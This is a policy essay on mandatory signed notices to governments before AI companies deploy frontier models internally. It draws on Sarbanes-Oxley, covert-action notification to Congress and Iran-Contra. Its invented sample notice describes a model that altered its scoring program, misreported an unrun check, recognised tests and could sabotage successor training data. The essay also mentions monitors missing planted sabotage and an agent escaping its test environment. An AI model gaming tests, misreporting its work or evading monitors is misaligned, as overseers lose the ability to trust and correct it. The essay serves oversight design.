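The best-known American precedent for making executives vouch for a filing is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the internal controls behind it. Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the section's requirements. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was wilful.

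Signing a notice makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance later, which is a reason to check the facts first. Many chief executives responded to the Act by asking the managers below them to certify their own parts of the accounts. An AI executive would have a similar reason to get written results from the heads of testing and security before signing, and an investigator could later ask for those documents.

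There is little evidence that certification itself improves accuracy. In 2002 the SEC ordered the top officers of nearly 950 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that shares in banking companies rose when their executives certified ahead of the deadline. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no such effect across the wider group. Share prices reflect what investors believed, so they don't directly measure whether the accounts became more accurate.

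A signature does not guarantee a conviction either. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rules. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in accounting fraud there.

AI certification would be even harder to enforce, because accountants have detailed standards for a fair set of accounts and nobody has an equivalent for an adequately tested model. It would be safer to have the officer certify things a person can know, such as which tests the company ran and what the results were. SB 1047 partly did this by requiring the signer to describe how they had verified compliance, the materials they had reviewed and the testing behind the statement, and to give contact details for any third parties they had relied on. The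 SEC, by contrast, prescribes the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, so executives don't have to write any of it themselves. An earlier draft of SB 1047, which LegiPlex reproduces, called for an annual certification under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that before the final vote.

### If the chief executive is the danger

A chief executive can stop a deployment, so they are the obvious person to sign the notice. But a chief executive who planned to misuse the model would sign anything that kept the regulator from intervening.

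A second signature would help, although every candidate has a weakness. The chief technology officer is closer to the facts but usually reports to the chief executive. A head of security or safety may know the most about the monitoring but also be the easiest to fire. An outside director is harder to remove but depends on what the staff report. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up an internal board to oversee internal deployment. The chair of that board might be the best choice if they didn't work for the chief executive.

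SB 1047's rules on staff complaints required a company to share complaints with officers and directors who weren't implicated in them. A notice law could usefully borrow this principle by requiring a second signer who took no part in the decision to deploy, and letting that person attach a dissent that the first signer couldn't remove. In a company whose founder controls the board, there might be nobody independent enough, but a chief executive who wanted to file a false notice would still have to deceive or recruit the second signer.

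Two honest signers could still be wrong if they relied on AI for their information. A company may use one model to monitor another, or to write up its test results. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to assess whether they can trust any model that helps run the safeguards, so the notice should at least disclose where the company relies on such a model.

### A sample notice

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, plans to give its research staff a model called Tern 4 on January 5, 2027. Its officers sign this notice the day before. The right-hand column shows where the idea for each field comes from.

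| Field | Larkspur's entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tern 4, checkpoint of December 28, 2026; successor to Tern 3, which is on public sale | Charnock and colleagues, capabilities |
| Training | 3 × 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | SB 53's threshold |
| First use | January 5, 2027, 9 a.m. | California Legislature, SB 1047 |
| Tasks | Writing research code, running experiments, producing training data for Tern 5 | Charnock and colleagues, usage |
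| Permissions | May start small training runs and work for 8 hours without human steering; may not change monitoring software or copy model weights | Maheshwari and colleagues, opportunity |
| Access | About 240 employees; 12 may use a helpful-only version | Maheshwari and colleagues, insider threats |
| Outside parties | Four contractors from a data company | Section 3093, on third parties in a covert action |
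| Difference from public models | Completes 61 of 100 research engineering tasks; Tern 3 completes 38 | Charnock and colleagues, capabilities |
| Known misbehaviour | Altered the scoring program in 3 of 400 test runs; once reported a check it had not run | Maheshwari and colleagues, motive |
| Safeguards | Tern 3 monitors every session and caught 87 of 100 planted sabotage attempts; a person reviews each change to training code | Charnock and colleagues, safety mitigations |
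| Tests not run | Biological weapons study, because the outside laboratory is not available until February 8 | Maheshwari and colleagues, explained omissions |
| Strongest reason for doubt | Tern 4 identified 30 percent of tests as tests, so it may behave worse in real work | Maheshwari and colleagues, counterarguments |
| New notice required if | It works unsteered for over 24 hours, gains access to monitoring software, or receives another 3 × 10^25 operations of training | Kwon and Casper, on triggers for reassessment; SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold |
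| Decision | Chief executive approved use on December 30, 2026 | Section 3093, on the President's determination |
| Signatures | Chief executive, who read the test summary; chair of the deployment board, who also interviewed the head of testing. No dissent | SB 1047, on the signer's checks; Stix and colleagues, on the board |

An official could read this notice in five minutes and find something to ask about. For example, Tern 3 missed 13 of the 100 planted attempts. A person will review changes to training code, but the notice lists no review of the training data that Tern 4 produces, and that data could carry a hidden fault into Tern 5. The notice contains little that would help a competitor copy the model, though a competitor would be interested in the research score and the existence of Tern 5.

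### Would notices become boilerplate?

Larkspur's notices might start out informative but no longer be so by the tenth. Lawyers tend to reuse wording that has caused no trouble before, as they do in the risk warnings in company reports. They might write that "appropriate monitoring is in place", which is hard to prove false. Larkspur could use its own model to produce pages of such prose, and an official who received enough of it would stop reading.

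The form of the questions can prevent some of this. Larkspur had to enter a number for the sabotage attempts its monitor caught, and a number can turn out to be wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues also want companies to explain why they left out evidence, because a regulator can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the testing. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR stated that the model's limited ability to act on its own made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. Companies could in time learn to write stock explanations too, but a specific one, such as "the laboratory is not available until February 8", gives an official a date to ask again.

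If a model and its permissions haven't changed, an accurate quarterly report should look much like the last one, and the IAPS standard allows a developer largely to reaffirm its earlier safety case. A regulator could require each new filing to mark what has changed, so that officials don't have to search for it.

Precise questions have a drawback too. A company that must report how many planted attacks its monitor missed can improve its figure by planting easier ones, or avoid having a figure by planting none. A blank entry with a reason would at least show that the company hadn't run the test. An easy test would be harder to detect from the notice alone, because catching 98 out of 100 attacks could mean either that the monitor is good or that the attacks were easy to catch.

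## Who should receive the notices, and what could they do with them?

Larkspur admits in its notice that its monitor missed 13 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. If the notice were public, that figure would show thieves and hostile governments how often the company's monitoring fails, so its lawyers would look for a way to leave it out. An official who reads the notice in confidence can ask what the company is doing about the missed attempts. The main argument for confidential disclosure is that a government can ask a company for more if the answers stay private. California's legislators made this trade when they replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries.

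A confidential notice also leaves a dated record outside the company. Suppose Tern 4 plants a fault in the training data for Tern 5 in March 2027, and investigators find it a year later. Larkspur's officers couldn't claim that Tern 4 had always behaved well in tests, because they signed a statement on January 4, 2027, that it had altered the scoring program in 3 of 400 runs. The officials who received the notice couldn't claim that they hadn't been told about those runs.

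But if a notice is confidential, only its few recipients can challenge what the company says about its model, whereas researchers and competitors could challenge a published claim. If the recipients don't understand the notice or can't respond to it, the company may still say afterwards that the government knew and raised no objection. Members of Congress who receive secret briefings have long complained of much the same problem.

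### What members can do after a secret briefing

The Congressional Research Service sets out four criticisms of Gang of Eight notifications. Members can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Presidents have used the restricted briefings too often. Officials sometimes gave members no chance to approve or disapprove of the programme, and sometimes gave them too little information for meaningful oversight.

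All but the complaint about overuse come from a dispute over surveillance, not covert action. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor international communications of people in the United States without court orders. Because the programme gathered intelligence, it didn't need a finding, but the White House restricted briefings on it to a few members of Congress. The episode is therefore good evidence of what a member can do after such a briefing, but not of how well the covert action statute works.

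Senator Jay Rockefeller had been the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since January 2003, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he first learned of the surveillance at a briefing that July. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand on the day of the briefing, July 17, explaining that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult staff or counsel. Media Matters (2006) quotes him as concluding that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

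Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the programme had become public. The committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, replied that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Supporters of restricted briefings make a similar case, and Representative Peter Hoekstra recalled that he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed.

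Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have done more. But a member has to know whether an objection is sound before risking much on it, and Rockefeller couldn't ask the people who might have told him. His letter at least proved that he had raised concerns at the time. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* reports that Cheney later dismissed the letter as an attempt at self-protection and insisted that in the crucial meetings "everybody in the room signed up to it".

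An AI notice law could prevent that argument by stating that receiving a notice doesn't count as approval. It could also let each recipient attach a dated comment to the notice that neither the company nor the agency could remove.

Congress tried to improve its briefings in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee wanted to let the committees, instead of the President, decide when to restrict briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder changes. Presidents already had to give reasons for restricting a briefing, but the new law required them to do so in writing. It also required written notice of significant changes to an operation, and it introduced the 180-day review and the duty to give other committee members a general description. These changes made it harder to keep the full committees uninformed indefinitely, but they didn't give the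 eight a right to take notes or bring an adviser.

The committees could have granted those rights themselves. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when to inform their colleagues, under procedures that the committees would write. The Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Members who took part said that any procedures that did exist came at the executive branch's insistence. A law on AI notices would do better to guarantee from the start that recipients may keep a copy, talk to one another and consult cleared technical staff.

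Recipients of AI notices would need that help more than the Gang of Eight does. *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's official history of its relations with Congress, says that covert action suits politicians because they can judge it without mastering volumes of technical data. A senator can form a view on whether the CIA should arm a radio station's guards, but a senator reading Larkspur's notice without help would not know whether catching 87 of 100 sabotage attempts was good.

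Even experienced overseers can miss something important in what officials tell them. In April 1984, Senator Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious to read in a newspaper that the CIA was behind the mining of harbours in Nicaragua. The CIA's director, William Casey, pointed out that he had mentioned the mining in two committee hearings. Most committee members thought something so close to an act of war deserved far more emphasis, and Casey eventually conceded that the notification had been inadequate. An AI company could similarly disclose its most alarming test result deep in a long notice, where officials might overlook it.

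### When notice has changed a plan

Notice can have an effect even when the recipient has no veto. In the best-documented case, President Reagan signed a finding in 1988 that authorised the CIA to work with disaffected Panamanian officers to remove Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, by force if necessary. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 13 to 1 to have its chair ask Reagan to withdraw the finding. Members feared that the plan might lead to Noriega's assassination, according to a press account summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

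The administration thought the committee was overreacting, but it promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to kill him. It also put more money into nonlethal support for his opponents. President George H. W. Bush later told the committee that the promise no longer applied. After a coup against Noriega failed in October 1989, Bush's national security adviser publicly blamed the committee for holding the administration back, but the committee's chair denied that it had. People who can influence a secret decision can also make it worse, and others may blame them for the result.

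The evidence on Suriname comes from the press. ABC Nightline (1983) reported that Casey had told both intelligence committees in December 1982 about a plan to overthrow the country's government. According to the programme, members objected almost unanimously and the administration dropped the plan. The White House and the CIA declined to comment, but the programme said *The New York Times* had confirmed the story through its own sources.

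The record is less clear on a proposal to help favoured candidates in Iraq's January 2005 elections. Time's *How Much U.S. Help?* reported that members of both parties had questioned a secret finding. Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader and so one of the Gang of Eight, complained forcefully to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, according to Rediff's *CIA's Iraq plan shot down* (2004). According to The Irish Times' *Bush backed covert election aid for Iraqi parties*, sources close to the White House later said that Bush had signed the finding, or was about to, when Congress objected, and that he withdrew it. But the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the administration went ahead over the objections. Democracy Now!'s *Sy Hersh Charges Bush Admin Interfered in Iraq Elecs* (2005) summarises his claim and a spokesperson's denial. The objections probably changed the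 official plan, but whether they stopped the activity is still disputed.

On Panama and Suriname, the administration had informed the full committees, whose members could talk to one another and, in the Panama case, vote. There is no comparable evidence of eight isolated leaders stopping an operation, although such a success would be especially likely to stay secret. The Suriname story also reached the public through congressional sources, so the case supports both telling Congress and the fear that Congress leaks.

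The CIA's history concludes that most administrations back off if a committee still opposes a plan after thorough discussion. They want Congress's support if the operation goes wrong, and they need its money if the operation lasts. Larkspur would have less reason to back off, because it doesn't need Congress's money to use Tern 4. It might still care about federal contracts, or worry that ignoring a warning would lead to a stricter law.

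### Where AI notices could go

The Commerce Department is the obvious federal recipient. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, already has voluntary testing arrangements with developers, so its staff could understand a notice and ask sensible questions. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre's independence is weaker. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff might still assess a model honestly, but the White House could learn what they found and influence what they did next.

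Congress may give the Commerce Department more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a change from the earlier FRONTIER text, so California could keep collecting its own reports.

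Cal OES, which receives California's summaries, doesn't answer to the President, so it would be a useful second recipient if the federal government could ignore or misuse a notice. But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the state still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models. SB 53 also doesn't require the officials who read the filings to hold federal security clearances.

Congressional leaders, unlike a technical agency, have independent political standing and represent both parties, but few could interpret a notice without help. They also have little time. If ten companies each filed six notices a year, the leaders would receive more than one a week. They could hold hearings, propose legislation or press the regulator to act, but they couldn't order Larkspur to do anything.

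In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman planned to voluntarily brief both the Trump administration and members of Congress on the next generation of models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). He was also due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and one of the Gang of Eight, days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, 2026). In a voluntary briefing, though, the company chooses what to disclose, to whom and when.

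Leaks become more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 percent with eight recipients and about 30 percent with 36, the combined membership of the two intelligence committees when the CIA's history appeared. Real leaks aren't independent, and staff and computer systems add further risks. Still, to reduce the chance of a leak, a law might give a few members good technical support instead of sending every notice to two full committees.

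Fear of leaks can also be an excuse. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump justified not telling Congress beforehand by saying that it "has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026). Although this was a military operation and not a covert action under a finding, if an official can withhold notices merely by citing the risk of leaks, congressional leaders may stop receiving them when they matter most.

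### Could a standing board do better?

A permanent board could combine technical knowledge with security clearances. Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create a board that looks similar, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Secretary of Commerce would sponsor each member for a Top Secret clearance, and the board could meet in closed session to discuss classified or proprietary information.

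The board would design tests to determine which abilities pose serious risks and write best practices on topics such as cybersecurity and the danger from company insiders, but it wouldn't receive notices. Separately, developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The bill puts this requirement under a heading about testing before public release, so it probably wouldn't cover a model used only by staff.

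Congress could add notices to the board's duties, but the membership would need to change first. Federal agencies would choose some members, and the Secretary of Commerce would choose the outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. An expert employed by a rival could learn about Larkspur's best model by reading the company's notice. The bill requires members to withdraw from deliberations and votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but by then the expert might already know what Tern 4 could do.

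The executive branch would also control who stayed on the board, because a member would lose their seat if the Secretary decided they shouldn't see classified information. A board that might have to criticise the administration's handling of a notice would need better protection against its members being removed.

Reserving seats for each party wouldn't be enough either. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, has five members, and by law no more than three can come from the same party. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving the board without a quorum.

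Congress could instead put a board in the legislative branch, with each party's leaders choosing half the members. The President couldn't dismiss them. The board could read notices, question companies and warn Congress, but an executive agency would have to issue any order to suspend a model's use, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't let an official it can remove carry out the laws.

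| Recipient | Expertise | Independence | Risk of leaks | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's AI centre | Strongest of the existing bodies | Weak against White House pressure | Moderate; experienced with company secrets, but a target for hackers | Little now; three proposals would create a Commerce regulator able to block models |
| Cal OES | Growing | Independent of the President, but answers to the governor | Moderate; access limited by need, no federal clearance required | No express power to inspect or stop a model |
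| Congressional leaders | Weak without technical staff | Strong if both parties receive notices directly | Low with few recipients, but hard to control what members say | Hearings, political pressure and legislation |
| Warner's board, if Congress added notices | Potentially strong | Weak; executive officials choose the members | Cleared members, but some could work for rivals | Advice and tests only |
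| Board in the legislative branch | Depends on its staff | Strong against the President | Low if small and cleared | Can question and warn, but not give orders |

No single recipient does well on all four counts. The most promising arrangement would probably be for developers to send the full notice to a technical office in Commerce and, at the same time, to a small group in Congress with equal numbers from each party. The members would need help from a few specialists with security clearances, perhaps from the Government Accountability Office, which already advises Congress on technology. Commerce could then investigate or act, and people outside the executive branch would know that it had been warned.

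Cal OES might receive only the company's name, the date of the notice and a reference number. It could compare these with California's quarterly summaries without holding another copy of Larkspur's most sensitive information. But the state would lose some of the benefit of an independent review, and a state with strong technical staff might reasonably demand the full notice.

### If the government wants the model for itself

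Officials who learn of a model's dangerous ability may decide to use it. If Anthropic had filed a notice when its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, officials would have had about six weeks' warning of a model unusually good at cyberattacks. They could have used that time to repair government systems, but they could also have asked Anthropic for private access to break into foreign networks or spy on people in their own country.

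A company might find such a request hard to refuse. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, Tucker (August 2026) described companies pitching ideas that would protect their federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as ad hoc. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If the same officials influence both a company's contracts and its release dates, they can reward it for sharing a model quietly.

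The current bills do little about this. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act forbids federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting rules. But it lets Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and doesn't expressly forbid those agencies from using what they learn in their own operations. An intelligence agency might use a report to decide which company to approach, even if a regulator couldn't use it to impose a general safety rule.

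Warner's bill raises the problem more directly, because an agency that has a model's weights can run it. The NSA has the expertise to test a model's cyber abilities securely, but it also spies on foreign communications. Larkspur's notice would be less dangerous to share, since nobody could run Tern 4 from a description of it. Congress could preserve that advantage by keeping notices separate from any demand for the model itself.

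Notifying both branches would make it riskier to exploit a model secretly, because somebody outside the administration would know that it existed. This would help less when one party controlled both branches, especially under Moran's bill, which would favour the majority and rely on Commerce to inform Congress. The executive branch doesn't always inform both parties. Before the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration told Republicans but not Democrats, according to PolitiFact. A company should therefore file directly with members of both parties, so that no official can choose whom to leave out.

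Bipartisan notice has limits too. Both parties might want the government to use a powerful model against a foreign enemy, and too few members might worry about its use at home. Rockefeller knew about the NSA's surveillance for more than two years before it became public, but that didn't stop it. Notifying both parties makes misuse harder to deny, and perhaps less tempting, but doesn't by itself prevent it.

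Congress could also bar agencies from using the notices to plan operations or award contracts, and require any agency that asks for an internal model to report the request to everyone who received the notice. Existing law would cover only some of the ways agencies might use these models. The President would need a finding if the CIA secretly used Tern 4 to influence an election abroad, but not if the NSA used it only to gather intelligence.

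## What would stop firms from filing late or after the fact?

Larkspur's officers signed their notice the day before the research staff started using Tern 4. Another company might wait a month and sign once it knew how things had turned out. The Reagan administration did much the same with its arms sales to Iran. It later signed a finding in advance but did not tell Congress.

### The Iran findings

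The sales began when Israel proposed sending Iran American-made missiles, which the United States would replace. In return, Iran would use its influence to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, part of the final report of the prosecutor who investigated the affair, does not establish exactly when President Reagan approved the plan but puts his approval no later than August 23, 1985. Israel delivered 96 anti-tank missiles on August 20 and 408 more on September 14. Reagan signed no finding for these shipments, and nobody told Congress.

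In November, after a European country refused to let a planeload of anti-aircraft missiles land, a CIA officer arranged for an airline that the agency secretly owned to carry them. Eighteen missiles reached Tehran on November 24. The agency's help was a covert action that needed a finding, and further operations stopped while officials drafted one. Reagan signed it on December 5, eleven days after the delivery. In it he purported to approve what the CIA had already done and directed officials not to notify Congress.

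The December finding openly described a trade of arms for hostages. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, destroyed the only known signed copy on November 21, 1986, because he thought it would embarrass the President. Congress (1987) concluded that the administration had clearly never intended to disclose it. The committees investigating the affair learned of it only when they compelled Poindexter to testify under a grant of immunity.

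The next finding came before the activity it covered. Reagan signed a draft on January 6, 1986, without realising that it was a draft, and a revised version on January 17. The United States then sold Iran 1,000 anti-tank missiles in February. The administration again decided not to tell Congress. Members found out after a Beirut magazine reported on the dealings on November 3, 1986, 290 days after the January 17 finding and 440 days after the first shipment. Even then, officials told congressional leaders that the United States had taken no part in any transfers before January 1986, the period for which they had no proper finding.

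The Reagan administration said it hadn't told Congress about its arms sales to Iran because a leak might endanger the hostages. In Congress's *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the investigating committees replied that officials had meanwhile shared the secret with an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. Iranian government officials and private citizens without security clearances also knew. The committees thought the White House had kept quiet because it expected objections, and might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it. Congress had an interest in that interpretation, but the official reason is hard to believe given who else knew.

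### What does "timely" mean?

Congress deliberately left the phrase "timely fashion" vague when it wrote the rule in 1980. President Carter maintained that a duty to report every operation beforehand would interfere with his constitutional responsibilities, and the vague wording let both sides go on disagreeing. Some members read the exception very narrowly. Senator Daniel Inouye said he could imagine withholding notice only if the country were under attack and the President had no time to consult.

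The Justice Department (1986) took a much broader view in an opinion for the Attorney General dated December 17. It argued that secret negotiations are central to the President's power, so the law must leave him free to choose "a reasonable moment" to tell Congress. In its view, he could wait at least until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. The Department was defending a delay that the magazine story had ended six weeks earlier.

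On that reading, a President might never have to report an operation that kept failing. After each disappointing shipment, Americans were still in captivity, so the reason for secrecy remained, and the sales went on for more than a year. A developer could similarly argue that if a new model's success depends on surprising competitors, the "reasonable moment" to notify the government is the day of release, when the model becomes public anyway.

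The 1991 ban on retroactive findings addressed the problem with the December finding but not the one with the January finding. The 48-hour limit for emergencies applies only to writing the finding, and the U.S. Code still doesn't define "timely" notice to Congress. President George H. W. Bush wrote to the House committee's chair that he expected to give notice within a few days and would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay. The negotiators printed the letter in their report and endorsed "within a few days" as the meaning of "timely". The Congressional Research Service similarly infers that Congress had in mind a brief period of extra secrecy at the start of an operation. A President who signed a proper finding and told nobody for ten months would go against that understanding, but could still make the Justice Department's argument.

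When the President doesn't tell Congress about a covert action in advance, the law requires him to do so "in a timely fashion." That phrase is vague because Congress and the President both claim constitutional power over secret operations. A private company such as Larkspur has no such claim, so Congress could set a deadline in hours in an AI law. The company then couldn't use vague wording to justify a delay.

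### When the AI deadlines start to run

The AI rules do set numerical deadlines. Kodama and Chen give the deadlines for reporting incidents in California, New York and the EU, and the two House bills set their own. The table also includes California's vetoed SB 1047.

| Rule | Filing | Deadline | What starts the clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The calendar |
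| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of an incident, or of the imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | The calendar |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incident report | 72 hours | An incident |
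| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident report | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | An incident |
| H.R. 9477, not enacted | Report of an incident, near miss or dangerous capability | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Knowledge or reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act, not enacted | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | The calendar |
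| FRONTIER Act, not enacted | Critical safety incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Facts supporting a reasonable belief in an incident; discovery, for the 24-hour report |
| California, SB 1047, vetoed | Signed statement about the model | 30 days | First use beyond training and evaluation |

Only the vetoed bill's deadline clearly runs from the start of use. (The EU Code's Model Report might too, if Pistillo is right about when a model counts as being on the market.)

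Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, Larkspur's security staff see that an outsider has copied Tern 4's weights. If the FRONTIER Act were law, the company would have to report the theft by 9 a.m. on Thursday. H.R. 9477 would give it until the following Monday, and the EU Code, where it applied, until Saturday. California would require no report unless the theft led to death or injury. Both House bills count the time from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so executives couldn't gain time by debating whether to call the event a theft. But none of these incident rules would have required a report on January 5, when Larkspur began using Tern 4, because nothing had gone wrong.

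Under H.R. 9477, Congress would hear later than Commerce, which would have another 48 hours to inform the ten congressional leaders. That deadline would apply only to reports of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

### The odds of a summary arriving in time

If no incident occurs, a state has to rely on the periodic summaries. Suppose these are due every 91 days, and staff use a model for 42 days before its release. If use begins at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a summary falls due before the release is 42/91, or 46 percent. In the other 54 percent of cases, the model is public before any summary is due.

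Claude Mythos Preview matches this example. It was used internally for 42 days, from February 24, 2026, until its announcement on April 7. A summary due on March 31 would have arrived a week before the announcement. If the 42 days had begun on April 1, they would have ended on May 13, before the next summary was due at the end of June.

The 46 percent figure is a favorable estimate for the rule. It depends on the summary mentioning the new model, which SB 53 doesn't require, and on the company not timing its start around the due dates. A company that starts the day after a due date has nearly three months before the next summary is due.

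More frequent summaries would help, up to a point. A monthly summary would always fall due during 42 days of use, but it would fall due during a two-week period slightly less than half the time. A deadline that runs from first use doesn't depend on when in the month use begins, although its length still matters. SB 1047's 30-day deadline would have required a statement 12 days before the end of the 42 days, but none during a two-week period.

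### Fixing the date

Congress couldn't copy the ban on retroactive findings word for word, because that ban stops a president from authorising covert action after the fact, and an internal-use notice wouldn't authorise anything. But a law could count a notice only from the moment the government received it and treat the earlier days of use as a violation. If Larkspur's officers had signed on January 20, they would still have had to give January 5 as the first day of use. They couldn't later have cited the notice as proof that the government had known about Tern 4 from the start.

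The regulator should also keep every version of an amended incident report, with its date. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer amend a report "as necessary", which is sensible because early reports are often wrong. But a company could also use this provision to send two vague lines within 72 hours and write the real account after learning what investigators had found.

Sometimes a company will have a decent reason to use a model before notifying the government. For example, hackers might be inside Larkspur's network at 3 a.m. on Saturday, January 2, when Tern 4 is the company's fastest tool for finding software faults. The 48-hour rule for emergency findings would adapt well to this case. An officer would record the decision in writing at the time, and the company would send the full notice by 3 a.m. on Monday, explaining why it couldn't wait.

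Shortage of time should be the only acceptable reason for filing late. In 1986 the White House had plenty of time to notify Congress but withheld notice on grounds of secrecy. Congress's investigating committees pointed out that officials can make a strong argument for secrecy about any covert action. Developers could make the same argument about almost any unreleased model.

The regulator also needs a reliable date of first use to decide whether a notice is late. A company's systems can record when employees first gain access to a model, when servers load it and when its code enters the company's software. A law could require time-stamped deployment logs that staff can add to but not alter. It could also set a minimum period for keeping them, perhaps the five years that the EU Code sets for incident documentation. A short period would be risky. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive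 Summary* says investigators found much of the best evidence of the Iran-Contra cover-up in their last year of active work, too late for most prosecutions.

The weakness of logs is that the company holds them. On the day Poindexter destroyed the finding, Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the operation, shredded stacks of memoranda. He missed a copy of one memo, and Justice Department lawyers discovered from it that money from the arms sales was going to the Nicaraguan rebels. Someone outside the company should therefore hold evidence from the first day.

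A cryptographic commitment lets a company deposit such evidence without handing over the document. Larkspur would write its notice, add a long random number and run both through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. When it first used the model, it would send the regulator only the string. When it later handed over the notice and the random number, the regulator would repeat the procedure, and the strings wouldn't match if Larkspur had changed even a comma. The random number stops anyone who steals the string from testing guesses about the notice. Larkspur could also include a hash of the model's weights to settle any later dispute over which checkpoint the notice described.

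The string would prove that the text existed by a certain date, but not that it was true. Until Larkspur handed over the notice, officials would know only that the company had started using something. A dishonest company could also deposit one string for a reassuring notice and another for an alarming one, then reveal whichever notice suited it. The law would have to allow only one deposit per model and set a date for revealing the text.

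If the regulator receives the full notice at first use, its own dated receipt is better evidence of timing than a commitment. A commitment seems most useful where a company gets a few extra days to deliver the text. A second recipient such as Cal OES could also keep the commitment string and later use it to confirm that Commerce's copy was the original.

### Would penalties keep companies quiet?

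Suppose Larkspur discovers on March 1 that one team had been using an early checkpoint of Tern 4 since December 14, three weeks before the officers signed. If correcting the notice brings a penalty, the company may prefer to say nothing. H.R. 9477 has this problem because its protection for companies that file reports doesn't extend to breaches of the reporting rules, so a late report could be used as evidence of the breach. Both House bills also count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that admits a mistake faces a larger penalty the longer the mistake has lasted.

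Iran-Contra gives this worry some support. The Office of Independent Counsel concluded that Poindexter and Attorney General Edwin Meese had tried to create a false account of the 1985 sales because they believed the sales were illegal and wanted to protect the President. It based this on notes kept by Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, though Meese said in 1992 that he didn't recall the statements in them. Fear of the law probably made the truth harder to get. But the sales would have been a political disaster even if they had been legal, so we can't tell from this case how much of the concealment came from legal risk.

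A company that cares only about money will come forward if the penalty for a voluntary correction is smaller than the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50 percent, coming forward has to cut the penalty by more than half, and if it is 10 percent, by more than 90 percent. But with a discount that large, a company could use a model in secret for six weeks, claim to have just discovered the missed filing, and pay very little.

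The discount should therefore depend on what the officers knew and how quickly they acted. The limit could be H.R. 9477's seven days, which would give Larkspur until March 8 to correct its notice. Larkspur would lose the discount if the regulator asked about the team first, or if the records showed that an officer had known since January.

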